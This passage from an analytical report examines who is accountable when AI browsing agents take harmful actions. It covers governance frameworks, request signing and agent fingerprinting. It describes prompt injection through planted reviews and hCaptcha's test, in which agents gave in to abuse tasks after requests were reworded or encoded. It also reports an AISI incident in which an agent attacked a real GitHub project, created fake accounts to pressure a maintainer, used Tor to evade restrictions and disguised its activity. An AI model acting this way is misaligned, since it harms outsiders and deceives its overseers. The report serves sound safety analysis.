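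Faults are also harder to separate in an agent than in a rented server. Engineers can usually tell a broken disk from a badly set firewall. But if an agent changes a delivery address, the causes may include the review, the model's weakness, the harness that passed the review to the model, and the shop's failure to ask for a second login. The six agencies describe a case in which several agents share payment approvals, and scattered logs make it hard to determine which component caused an error.

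### Anthropic's four layers

In April 2026 Anthropic described an agent as having four parts: a model, a harness, tools and an environment. The model supplies the reasoning, and training shapes how it behaves. The harness supplies instructions and guardrails, such as a rule to flag any expense above $100 or never to submit a claim without the user's confirmation. Tools are the services the agent can use. Without access to expense software, Claude can read a receipt but not file it. The environment covers the product the agent runs in and the files, websites and systems it can reach, so the same agent poses different risks on a company laptop than on a personal phone.

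Anthropic calls each layer both a source of capability and a potential point of oversight. It observes that most policy discussion centres on the model, but that a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment can undermine a well-trained model. This is a fair correction to the view that training alone could solve the problem.

However, the four layers are parts of a product, and a part can have several owners. When a user orders dog food through Claude for Chrome, Anthropic supplies the model and the harness, while the environment includes Google's browser, the user's logged-in accounts and the pet shop's website. Anthropic does not name an owner for each layer, and it treats the shop only as a place the agent can go.

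Anthropic trains and monitors its models but leaves the choice of tools, data, permissions and environments largely to its customers. It writes that security depends "on choices made by every party involved". That is true, but a customer whose agent has wrongly deleted files could not use this statement to determine who should have prevented it. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in placing much of the responsibility outside the model.

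Some protections might not need a separate owner at each company. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, which Walmart's Agent Gateway uses, and donated it to a foundation within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic argues that open protocols let people design security into shared infrastructure once, instead of patching each deployment. This could spare a small shop some work, though somebody would still have to maintain the protocol and each party would have to use it correctly.

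### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government assigns duties more precisely. Under the Infocomm Media Development Authority's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee the agents, remain accountable for what the agents do, whether the organisation built the agent or bought it. The digital ministry announced the framework, which is guidance for deploying organisations, at Davos in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The current version, 1.5, dates from 20 May and draws on feedback from more than 60 companies.

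IMDA then divides the work inside the organisation. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and which data they may reach. Product teams build, test and monitor them, while cybersecurity teams set the minimum guardrails and attack the system to find weaknesses. Employees who use the agents have to attend training and report problems.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC supplied an example from its Singapore office, where three agents help draft sections of internal reports. One person, the "use case owner", is accountable for responsible use and for ensuring human oversight. A risk team advises on controls, and an internal development group builds the guardrails and watches for changes in the underlying model. Subject specialists then review each draft before anyone relies on it. The roles are clear, but they all sit within one firm, and the agents draft text instead of moving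 money.

IMDA relies mainly on contracts for duties outside the organisation. A deployer should agree with its suppliers on who handles security, performance guarantees and data protection. It should ask for features such as a separate identity for each agent and a log of the tools it used. If a supplier can't provide them, the deployer should consider another product, build its own or narrow the task. A small company probably can't get special terms from OpenAI or Google, so narrowing the task may be its only realistic choice.

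IMDA recommends that deployers require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, including payments, permanent deletions and sending messages, and before behaviour that is unusual for that agent. Users may add their own thresholds, such as approval for purchases above a certain amount. IMDA also prefers fixed limits to written instructions, so a deployer should block access to a tool instead of telling the model not to use it.

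The framework also covers people approving prompts without reading them. IMDA suggests that deployers track how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, because few rejections or very fast answers may indicate rubber-stamping. Claude Code users accept 97% of permission prompts, which would probably count as a sign of rubber-stamping whether or not they read them.

IMDA's diagram of the companies involved runs from model developers through platform, system and tooling providers to deployers and end users. Walmart would fit into it as a tooling provider when an agent connects through the Agent Gateway, but has no place in it when the agent clicks through Walmart's website. IMDA recognises that agents which operate a browser can do anything a person could do there, without specially built tools, but it has not added the sites they visit to the diagram.

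### Guidance from cyber agencies, NIST and OWASP

The six agencies organise their advice by stages in an agent's life. The advice on design is mainly for developers, the advice on development is for developers and vendors, and the advice on deployment and operation is for vendors and operators. The agencies use "operators" to mean organisations that run agents, not companies that run websites.

The agencies also say that system designers or operators should decide when an action needs human approval, and should never leave that decision to the agent. They say agents should not carry out high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, without approval. They also want developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, which would let a company's systems distinguish an agent's requests from an employee's.

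They are less definite about accountability. They tell organisations to "clearly assign responsibility" for errors and to define who owns each risk, but they don't propose who that should be. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice would keep its agent away from the accounts folder, so there would be fewer dangerous actions to assign responsibility for. The advice is much less useful to a company that has already decided to let agents approve invoices.

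The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published several documents on agents, many of them still drafts. The most detailed on incidents is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. The document uses "super intelligence" to mean the most advanced AI systems. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies say the practices may also apply to deployers. They include giving agents only the access they need, building ways to stop them quickly, and opening a channel for affected outsiders to report incidents.

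This guidance defines an incident narrowly. The definition can include an agent that makes an unauthorised financial transaction on its own initiative. If a planted review tells an agent to change a delivery address, however, NIST, NSA and CISA treat the change as an instructed action, which does not count as the primary cause of a "control incident". Separating an agent that goes wrong by itself from one that an attacker has deceived makes sense for investigators, but the pet shop's customer loses the dog food in both cases. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticised NIST's playbook for leaving victims exposed.

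Other NIST work covers what companies need before they can divide duties. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how a business should identify its agents and what information their identities should carry. Elsewhere, NIST recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0, which lets a person give one service limited access to an account on another. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agents and defences against them, open for comment until 18 December. These documents may give companies a common vocabulary, but they don't specify who must hold a payment.

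NIST has discussion drafts of security controls for single agents and for groups of agents. IDMWORKS, which sells identity management services, expects the final versions between late 2026 and 2027. Once final, the controls would be compulsory for organisations that must follow US federal security rules. The law firm Pillsbury says NIST's wider initiative on agent standards may also influence what buyers demand from suppliers and possibly what regulators expect.

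OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the six agencies recommend as a resource. The list sorts dangers by type, such as an attacker redirecting an agent's goal or misusing its tools. A team building an agent can use it to check its own work, but it doesn't assign responsibility for each danger among the companies involved.

### Duties that no framework assigns

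| Guidance | Addressed to | Gates and who provides them | Duty for visited sites | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Customers, industry and policymakers | Anthropic trains and monitors; customers choose tools, permissions and environments | None | No |
| IMDA, May 2026 | Organisations that deploy agents | Deployers require approval for payments, deletions and other high-stakes actions | None, unless the site supplies a tool or direct connection | No |
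| Australian Signals Directorate and partners, May 2026 | Developers, vendors and organisations that run agents | Designers or organisations running agents decide which actions need approval | None | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Organisations training or evaluating agents; possibly deployers | The same organisations limit access and build ways to stop agents | Outside the stated audience | No |
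| NIST's drafts on identity and attacks, 2026 | Businesses and people who design, deploy or govern agents | Does not divide gates between companies | None | No; separate draft controls may bind some organisations later |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Teams that build and secure agents | Sorted by danger, not by company | None by role | No |

The clearest omission is the site where an action takes effect. None of this guidance requires the pet shop to ask for a new login before changing an address or to allow cancellations for an hour after an order, or requires anyone to remove a planted review. A bank may have duties under older laws, but these frameworks don't connect those duties to agents.

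It is also unclear who has to warn the site. If a model developer's monitoring finds the same malicious review in a thousand conversations, the developer could tell the shop to delete it. The six agencies make only a general recommendation that the industry share information about threats. The October guidance includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but that practice is part of a scheme that doesn't treat injection as the primary cause of an incident.

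Guidance written for organisations fits private users poorly, because no employer sets the agent's limits when a person orders dog food at home. IMDA recognises that organisations may deploy agents to outside users, so a company offering an agentic browser to the public could count as a deployer and have to require approval before payments. Yet Google and OpenAI, which offer such agents, make the user responsible for what the agent does.

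The frameworks also don't settle what happens when two companies share a role, as OpenAI and Google do when OpenAI's extension runs in Chrome. IMDA covers only the opposite case, where one organisation fills several roles.

### What agent makers had documented by the end of 2025

The 2025 AI Agent Index, by Staufer and colleagues, offers a way to compare these recommendations with practice. The researchers chose 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates. Twelve were chat products with tools, five were browser agents, and 13 were business platforms, many of which let customers build their own agents. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent, using public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies. They did not run experiments on the agents. The cut-off was 31 December 2025.

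Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which gave 240 entries across the 30 agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of those entries. The share of empty safety entries was 66% for business platforms, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight fields. Nine agents had no documented guardrails, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25.

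An empty entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Companies may test their agents without publishing the results, and the researchers distinguished between finding nothing and confirming that nothing existed. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 agents' makers sent substantive comments. Still, a written division of duties needs documents, because a deployer can't take over the work a supplier leaves undone if the supplier hasn't said what it does.

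Businesses that build agents on someone else's platform face this problem most directly. Staufer and colleagues found that companies offering such platforms, including Zapier and Salesforce, generally provided guardrails as optional modules and said little about built-in protection. For seven of the 13 business products, the companies described how customers could set up guardrails but described no sandboxing or other containment, which would limit the damage if the guardrails failed.

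HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, is an example of how an agent's layers can be split among companies. Its Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, and HubSpot's customers configure them by filling in templates. The agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one to run without approval whenever a record changes. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect the model. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither party fully controls or sees what the other contributes. They also think this lack of full control and visibility may encourage better safeguards, since a party that can't trust the next one has a reason to check it.

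The Index infers from such cases an "accountability diffusion where no single entity bears clear responsibility". An earlier paper on accountability in computing supports this interpretation, but the Index did not measure it. Its data show that companies published little about safety and often left guardrails to customers. That is consistent with diffused responsibility, but a company could publish nothing and still accept blame when its agent fails.

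Some makers have published more since the cut-off. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have released results on Gray Swan's injection benchmark. But both were already among the most open companies in 2025, so their progress is weak evidence that the business platforms where the Index found the largest gaps have improved. In May 2026 the six cyber agencies still considered the standards for securing agents immature.

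### Whether every dangerous action has a named owner

Dividing responsibility by layer can assign real duties, or it can let each party blame another layer when something goes wrong. One way to test a division is to list the dangerous actions an agent might take and name the party that must stop each one. That party needs enough information to recognise the action and a way to block it, and it must have accepted the duty or be legally bound to it. Other parties may run their own checks, but the responsible party can't excuse a failure by blaming them.

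If an employee's agent deletes the only copy of the company's accounts, responsibility is clear when the company has adopted Singapore's framework. The company is the deployer, and IMDA tells deployers to require approval before permanent deletions. If the company has also named the team that maintains the approval step, as PwC did for its report-drafting agents, it can't blame the model. The framework is voluntary, so at a company that hasn't adopted it, there may be no one responsible for requiring approval.

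Dividing responsibility by layer works less well for the home order of ten bags of dog food. IMDA's framework could make the browser company responsible for asking before the payment, while the company's terms hold the user responsible. Neither document overrides the other. The terms at least name a responsible party, but a user who saw only "Place order?" did not have the information needed to take responsibility for the order.

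The planted review that changes a delivery address fails the test. The model developer should train against injection, and the agencies want developers and vendors to filter what the agent reads. A deployer should require approval for high-stakes actions, but it decides whether an address change counts as one. The shop has no assigned task, and the parcel could still go to a stranger even if everyone else did theirs. Making the shop responsible for changes to its customers' accounts would fix this, since it can require fresh proof of identity before any change takes effect.

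One objection to the test is that nobody can list every dangerous action in advance. Clinton's agent at Anthropic did something nobody had planned for when it asked another agent, unprompted, to write a fix. A division of responsibility can partly avoid this problem by assigning effects instead of actions. One party would be responsible for payments and another for deletions, outgoing messages or account changes, however the agent caused them. The company that writes the harness could be responsible for any other effects by default, because every action the model proposes has to pass through its software.

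Getting a site and an agent's maker to accept their duties is harder when they have no contract with each other. Walmart's plan to admit agents under certain conditions comes closest to solving this. If Walmart's server enforces the budget a customer sets for an agent, Walmart is clearly responsible for any order that exceeds it. A small pet shop can't negotiate with every company that makes an agent, so it would need a platform such as Shopify to agree terms on its behalf.

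## Which party can recognise a dangerous action

Making one company responsible for payments and another for deletions helps only if each can tell which of those actions are harmful. The five views disagree about which company can do this. Supporters of developer responsibility point out that the model receives the user's request, while supporters of site control point to what the site operator knows about its customer. Each argument holds only for some actions.

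### Six actions and what each party sees

The table assumes that an agent clicks through ordinary web pages. "Payment company" means whichever bank, card issuer or processor moves the money. The entries are inferences from the data each party's software normally handles, not test results.

| Action | Model | Browser | Site | Payment company | Best placed to tell harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the wrong item | The request and the product page | The request, the page and the click | The item and past orders, but not the request | Amount, shop and spending habits, but rarely the item | Model or browser if the request was specific; otherwise the user |
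| Transfer to a new payee | The request and the text that supplied the account number | The same, plus the origin of that text | That the payee is new, and the customer's past transfers | Sometimes the history of the receiving account | The bank, which is often both site and payment company |
| Pasting private email text into another site | Both texts | Both texts and the origin of each | Text arriving in a form | Nothing | Browser |
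| Trying stolen cards at many shops | The card numbers in one task | The attempts in one browser | A few declined cards at its own checkout | Attempts at many shops | Payment company |
| Creating accounts in bulk | The instructions for one task | The sign-ups in one browser | Every sign-up on its service | Usually nothing | Site |
| Deleting a shared workspace | The request and any warning on the page | The request and the click | Who uses the workspace, and whether it can restore the files | Nothing | Site for the damage; user or employer for the intention |

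To spot a wrong purchase, a company needs to see both the order and the user's request. An agentic browser has both, because it keeps a history of the user's instructions and the agent's observations and responses, as Wang and colleagues describe. If the user asked for dog food without chicken and the basket contains chicken, a check in the browser could catch the error. The bank would see an ordinary pet shop charge whether or not the food contained chicken. If the user forgot to mention the dog's allergy, none of the companies would know about it, although the shop might notice that this customer has never bought dog food with chicken before.

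A bank can tell that a payee is new, and it may know that other customers have reported the account. But a new payee may be legitimate, such as a plumber being paid for the first time. The model and the browser have access to the source of the account number, which could be the plumber's invoice or a stranger's message, while the bank receives only the number. The best check would combine the bank's information with the number's source, but an ordinary web form doesn't transmit that source.

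When an agent enters private email text into a form on another site, it looks like any other submission to that site's operator. The model can see both the email and the form, but a planted instruction may be causing it to copy the text. Browser code can compare the origins, as SOPGuard does, and ask the user whether the text should leave the inbox.

When an agent tries stolen cards or creates fake accounts, the user usually intends the wrongdoing, and each step can look harmless by itself. A shop that sees three declined cards may have a customer whose cards have expired. A payment company that serves hundreds of shops can see similar attempts fail at dozens of them. The model's developer might also notice the pattern across tasks, but not if the criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The site has the fullest view of bulk sign-ups, though a school administrator creating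 200 pupil accounts can look much like a spammer. The administrator may have explained the purpose to the model, but a spammer can give the same explanation.

A site operator can tell whether 40 people used a shared workspace this morning or nobody has opened it for a year, but not whether the person deleting it meant to. An undo window is useful here because it lets the operator limit the damage without judging intent.

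Which party is best placed to recognise a dangerous action therefore depends on the action. This counts against giving the whole job to one party and supports assigning responsibility by effect. It also implies a larger role for payment companies, which none of the five views puts first.

A party can have the relevant information and still fail to recognise the danger. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) planted instructions disguised as helpful notes in web pages. The models could identify a page as a travel blog, for example, but didn't treat an instruction to visit an unrelated news site for "additional information" as suspicious. Those models, which included GPT-4o, are long out of date, and newer ones resist injection much better.

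Shapira and colleagues propose a separate model, similar to Chrome's critic, that judges each action against the user's task. They warn that if this model also read the agent's reasoning, the same planted text might mislead it. *What It Is, Not What It Says* explains that in many agents the proposed action is only a number the harness has given to a button, or a pair of screen coordinates. The harness has to add a description of what the button does before anyone can judge the click.

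### How agents identify themselves to sites

Site operators also face the problem of telling agents from people, which they must do before they can give agents narrower permissions.

The simplest way for a site to recognise an agent is to search the user-agent string in each web request for a name it knows. Google uses the name Google-Agent for agents that run on its own servers. According to Cloudflare's *Bot Information for Google-Agent*, the string lists Mozilla, Chrome and Safari, as an ordinary Chrome string does, and adds "Google-Agent". Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, explain that an agent may imitate a normal browser so that pages display properly. Anyone can send the same string, so a match does not prove who sent the request.

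A site can check the name if the agent's maker publishes a list of the numerical internet addresses its servers use. The site looks for the sender's address on that list. An address is harder to fake than a name because the site sends its reply there. This check doesn't work for an agent on the user's own computer, because its requests come from the user's address. It is also unreliable when the maker rents its servers, since the cloud company owns the addresses and has other customers. Meunier and Major add that buying dedicated addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge, which is a particular problem for small developers.

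Request signing uses cryptography instead. The general method, HTTP Message Signatures, is an internet standard with the number RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth is a proposed set of rules for using it with automated visitors, including AI agents. Meunier, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, set out the process in their draft:

1. The agent's maker creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at an address on the web, normally a fixed location on its own site.
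2. Before the agent sends a request, its software uses the private key to compute a signature over chosen parts of the request. These must include the name of the site that will receive it.
3. The software adds the signature to the request, along with a list of the parts it covers, its creation and expiry times, an identifier for the key and the address of the public key.
4. The receiving site fetches the public key, unless it already has a copy, and checks that the signature matches both the key and the request.
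5. The site then follows its own policy, which might be to serve the page, limit the number of requests or refuse them.

Someone who copies the agent's user-agent string can't produce a new signature without the private key. Signing also works from any internet address, so a maker can move its servers without asking every site to update a list.

A signature that meets only the minimum requirements may cover the site's name but not the page. Anyone who obtains such a signature can attach it to other requests to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major therefore recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, and they encourage agents to sign the page and the type of request as well. Even then, the signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually holds the contents of an order form. To protect the body, the agent has to add and sign a digest, a short code computed from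 it. Without a digest, the pet shop's check would give the same result whether the order was for one bag of dog food or ten.

### How many agents identify themselves

Staufer and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, seven of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six explicitly used strings like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, so they looked like ordinary browsers. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. An agent running in the user's own Chrome isn't necessarily disguising itself, since it has no other address to use. But the makers of Browser Use advertised that their agent could get past anti-bot systems and browse "like a human".

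The figure for signing is now out of date. Google added the Google-Agent string and its address ranges to its documentation on 20 March 2026, and some of its agents were starting to sign requests by 4 May, according to Google's *Changelog* (2026). Google still describes its signing as experimental in *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Web Bot Auth* reported that not all of Google's agents sign, and that those that do don't yet sign every request. Google tells sites to keep checking user-agent strings and addresses for now, according to Search Engine Journal.

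Google's progress may not help with the dog food order. Google-Agent is for agents hosted on Google's infrastructure, whereas auto browse works in the user's Chrome and sends its requests from the user's address. Signing is also harder there, because a private key inside every customer's browser would be much easier to steal than one guarded on a company's servers.

Some of the companies that filter traffic for websites have started to check signatures. Cloudflare does this through a programme called Signed agents, according to *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026). *FP-Agent* (2026) reports that other bot-detection companies have begun to adopt Web Bot Auth. A small shop that uses one of these companies wouldn't have to build the signature checks itself.

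The standard is unfinished and behind schedule. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, was due to submit the specifications for approval in April 2026, according to the group's charter on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, according to the revision history in IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The current version expires on 5 March 2027, and the group may change or replace it before then.

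The charter doesn't cover techniques for distinguishing people from bots that don't take part in the scheme. *FP-Agent* treats this gap as a central problem, because a voluntary scheme can't identify an agent whose maker doesn't join. Sites have to look for other signs that a visitor is an agent, and CAPTCHAs help less than they used to because an agent's model can often solve them.

One alternative is fingerprinting, which identifies software from small technical details of its requests and behaviour. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) examined six web agents this way. Browsers label each request to show, for example, whether it opens a page or loads an image. One of the agents, Browser Use, broke the rules for these labels in 89% of its requests, which neither human visitors nor ordinary bots did. All six agents also varied the order of their request headers, while a browser under human control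 keeps the order fixed. Skyvern, another of the six, otherwise came close to normal browsing.

These clues are useful against today's agents but may not last, because a developer who learns of them can fix the labels. An extension in the user's own Chrome is also likely to send Chrome's normal headers, which would leave the site with little evidence except the timing of clicks and typing.

### What a signature proves

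A valid signature shows that someone with a private key matching one at the published address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove that the key holder sent this copy, because someone else could have captured the signature and reused it before it expired. If the agent's maker guards its key and nobody has reused the signature, the site can tell which company's software sent the request. Meunier and Major state that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a simple script can use the same identity, so the signature may not even show that an AI model is involved.

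A signature also can't show that the user wanted the action or that nobody misled the agent. If a planted review persuades an agent to change the delivery address, the agent's software will sign that request like any other. The signature still helps if the shop requires a fresh login whenever an agent changes an address. Of the cases in the table, it would help most with bulk sign-ups, because a site could cap how many accounts each agent service creates. It would also tell the site which company to contact about a faulty or abused agent.

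Signatures could also help separate the roles of two companies. When an agent uses another company's remote browser, the agent and the browser can each sign the request, and the browser's signature can cover the agent's. The site then has a record that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature. Meunier and Major caution that this doesn't prove the agent's owner authorised the browser to act.

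Other proposals would give sites more information. Shapira and colleagues suggested an Agent-Origin Protocol, which would label every interaction with the agent's type and a unique identifier. A site could then ask for extra verification before publishing an agent's post, moderate it more strictly or mark it as coming from an agent. Agent developers, browser vendors, web platforms and standards organisations would have to agree on the label. The outline doesn't include a signature, so a dishonest sender could presumably leave the label out or copy another agent's. Shapira and colleagues list the protocol as relevant to only one of the nine kinds of attack they demonstrated.

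*Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes headers that would name the agent and the kind of user it represents, with a signature that sites could check against a public registry. The headers would also carry a token designed to link the agent to the user's existing account without revealing the user's identity, so that a newspaper subscriber's agent could read the articles the subscriber pays for. The token would be better evidence than a signature alone that a user had delegated something to the agent, but it wouldn't show that the user wanted a particular action. For example, if the token let an agent shop for dog food, the site still couldn't tell from it whether the user wanted ten bags.

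### The case against identification

A site can more easily turn away an agent that identifies itself. Amazon requires agents to identify themselves and also reserves the right to refuse them. Web Bot Auth would also make blocking more precise, and Meunier and Major list controlling bots' access and providing them with different content among its uses. Different content could mean a simpler page that an agent can read more reliably, but a shop could also show agents fewer discounts or higher prices. The user might never find out, because the agent would report the price it was given.

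Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant", and has used this to justify ignoring robots.txt. A person doesn't have to announce that they are sending an assistant to a shop, so on this view they shouldn't have to announce an agent either. The comparison is fair for reading a public page. It is weaker for orders and account changes, because an agent can visit thousands of shops in an afternoon and is much more likely than a human assistant to follow an instruction in a stranger's review to change the delivery address.

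Web Bot Auth could also disadvantage small developers. Any developer can publish a key and use the system without prior arrangement with a site, but sites decide which keys to trust, and many may accept only agents from companies they have heard of. Someone who runs an open-source agent at home could then lose access to much of the web. The IETF group's charter requires it to address effects on the web's openness and to avoid bottlenecks. Meunier and Major also write that a missing signature is no evidence that a visitor is automated or evading anything, though sites remain free to block unsigned requests.

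Signing also reduces privacy somewhat, because the site learns that the customer uses an agent and usually which company's. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual, since sites could use it to track that person. Yet one of their examples is an agent whose web address contains its owner's name, Alice. When people run their own agents, a stable public identity for the agent can also identify its owner.

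An agent's choice of action can also reveal private information. *AgentTell* (2026) studies a user who gives an agent two jobs on different sites in one session. The agent learns something private on the first site. The second site's page offers one action for each possible secret, plus some general actions that would complete the job equally well. The site's operator watches which action the agent takes. For example, an agent that has just read a medical letter might open a pharmacy's diabetes page when the general catalogue would have done. No private text crosses between the sites, so origin labels on text might not catch the leak. A site that could recognise agents could show such a page only to them.

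Sites might be able to separate wanted from unwanted agent traffic and limit the number of requests without tying a request to a specific sender, using a system described in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026). This would make it harder to exclude a rival's agent by name and would protect people who run their own agents. However, a shop that received a faulty order would not know which company to contact. Anonymous access therefore suits reading and searching better than payments or account changes, where the customer has usually logged in anyway.

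### Measurements that would settle who detects what

Researchers could test the table's inferences with pairs of cases that look alike but differ in whether the action is harmful. One pair might be a mistaken order for ten bags of dog food and the same order placed by a kennel. Each party's checks would receive only the data they have in normal use. The researchers would then record how many harmful cases each party caught and how many harmless ones it stopped. They should also record which cases only one party caught, because a second check adds little if it catches the same cases as the first.

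False alarms matter because harmful actions are probably rare. Suppose one purchase in 10,000 is harmful, and a check catches 90% of those but stops 1% of harmless purchases. In a million purchases, it would catch 90 harmful ones and interrupt 9,999 harmless ones, or about 111 false alarms for every harmful purchase caught. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce that ratio to about 11 to one. A company with a slightly lower catch rate but far fewer false alarms could be the better choice to run the check.

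Imitation websites would be enough to test models and browsers. Sites and payment companies are harder to test because their advantage comes from real customers' histories, which they can't simply hand to researchers. An independent tester could run the test cases inside each company and publish only the rates.

Testing whether sites can recognise agents is easier. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) sent AI agents to decoy websites and collected the agents' fingerprints. A broader study would include agents working in a user's own logged-in Chrome, since these are the hardest to tell from people. It would also include human visitors, to measure how often sites mistake people for agents.

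The same decoy sites couldn't show how real shops treat agents. To test that, researchers could send real shops identical shopping requests with and without a signature, and compare the prices, search results and refusals. If signed agents fared worse, their makers would have a good reason to stop signing requests.

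## Incidents and tests in which no party stopped the action

Incidents are rougher evidence than paired test cases, but they involve real services and people who weren't expecting an agent. Each one raises the questions of what the agent did, which parties had a check that could have stopped it, why none of those checks did, and who eventually noticed. The best-documented cases of 2026 come from tests of hacking ability in which the testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards. These tests didn't involve consumer browsing, and they can't be used to estimate how often agents make mistakes on everyday tasks such as reordering dog food.

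### hCaptcha's 20 abuse scenarios

hCaptcha, a company that sells bot protection to websites, tested five agents in October 2025. Its testers asked each one to carry out 20 common kinds of abuse, such as opening multiple accounts, trying out lists of card numbers and impersonating a customer to a support desk. They asked in plain English first. If the agent refused, they reworded the request, and then tried very basic tricks such as encoding it. hCaptcha's *Browser Agent Safety is an Afterthought for Vendors* (2025) gives these results, leaving out scenarios that didn't apply to a product:

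| Product | Scenarios counted | Completed | Partly completed | Refused | Lacked a needed feature | Gave in after one retry | Gave in after several tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | 19 | 16 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Computer Use | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini Computer Use | 16 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Manus AI | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Perplexity Comet | 18 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

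The agents completed 81 of the 89 scenarios counted, and Comet made the only two lasting refusals. The category counts don't quite add up. For example, Claude completed all 18 of its scenarios but also has three entries for a missing feature, and hCaptcha doesn't explain why.

When an agent failed to complete an action, the cause was usually a missing tool. Gemini tried to take over a session by inserting a login cookie and stopped only because its software couldn't insert one. Comet refused that request, but when a tester asked it to find hidden data on a site, it attacked the site's database by a method the tester hadn't mentioned. Several agents given only a card number made up the expiry date and security code.

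The model developers could have trained their models to refuse, and the companies running the agents could have filtered the requests. hCaptcha points out that in most of these products every request passes through the servers of the company running the agent. It doesn't describe the target sites' defences, so we can't tell from the test whether a real shop would have stopped the same agents.

Readers have good reasons to discount the report somewhat. hCaptcha ends it by recommending its own product, and doesn't publish the full list of requests, so nobody else can repeat the test. Some tasks are also ambiguous, since a person who resets a friend's password may be doing the friend a favour. hCaptcha concludes that the agents were "equally irresponsible", but in its own table three of them sometimes needed persuading and two never did.

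Still, Kumar and colleagues had found a similar willingness in most of the older models they tested as browser agents. Anthropic's own tests are the only evidence that its newer models refuse most malicious computer tasks. The independent tests by Wang and colleagues are more recent than hCaptcha's, but they measured resistance to malicious web pages rather than malicious users.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

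In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents running on seven models a hacking exercise. The agents had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

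In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code as a proposed change, and created fake accounts to pressure one of them into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused the accounts it left behind.

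Anthropic and OpenAI have classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. AISI had switched them off, as developers allow trusted testers to do, to measure the models' full capabilities. AISI also controlled the network. It used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, but here it left the internet open so that the agents could download tools. It hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the exercise as unsolvable within its permitted scope. The programmer and blogger Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the missing classifiers.

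The agent partly got around GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged the Tor traffic, and AISI shut down every run within an hour. There was no real-time monitoring of the agents themselves. After AISI told GitHub about the activity, GitHub confirmed that some of it broke its terms.

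One safeguard did work, because a human maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance. The maintainer was not part of the test and had no reason to expect an AI model backed by invented supporters.

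AISI then investigated why the model's own judgement hadn't stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. Agents on long tasks periodically condense their earlier work into a summary, and the researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. After about four such edits, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked directly, that an attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet even with 16 edits, it continued attacking in every sample. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 samples.

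This complicates the objection that a model can't be the main gate because it lacks information. Here the model had the information and could interpret it correctly when someone asked. This gives some support to designs like Chrome's critic, where the question comes from outside the task. But even when asked, Mythos 5 often took a settings file for an AI coding assistant as proof that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such a file.

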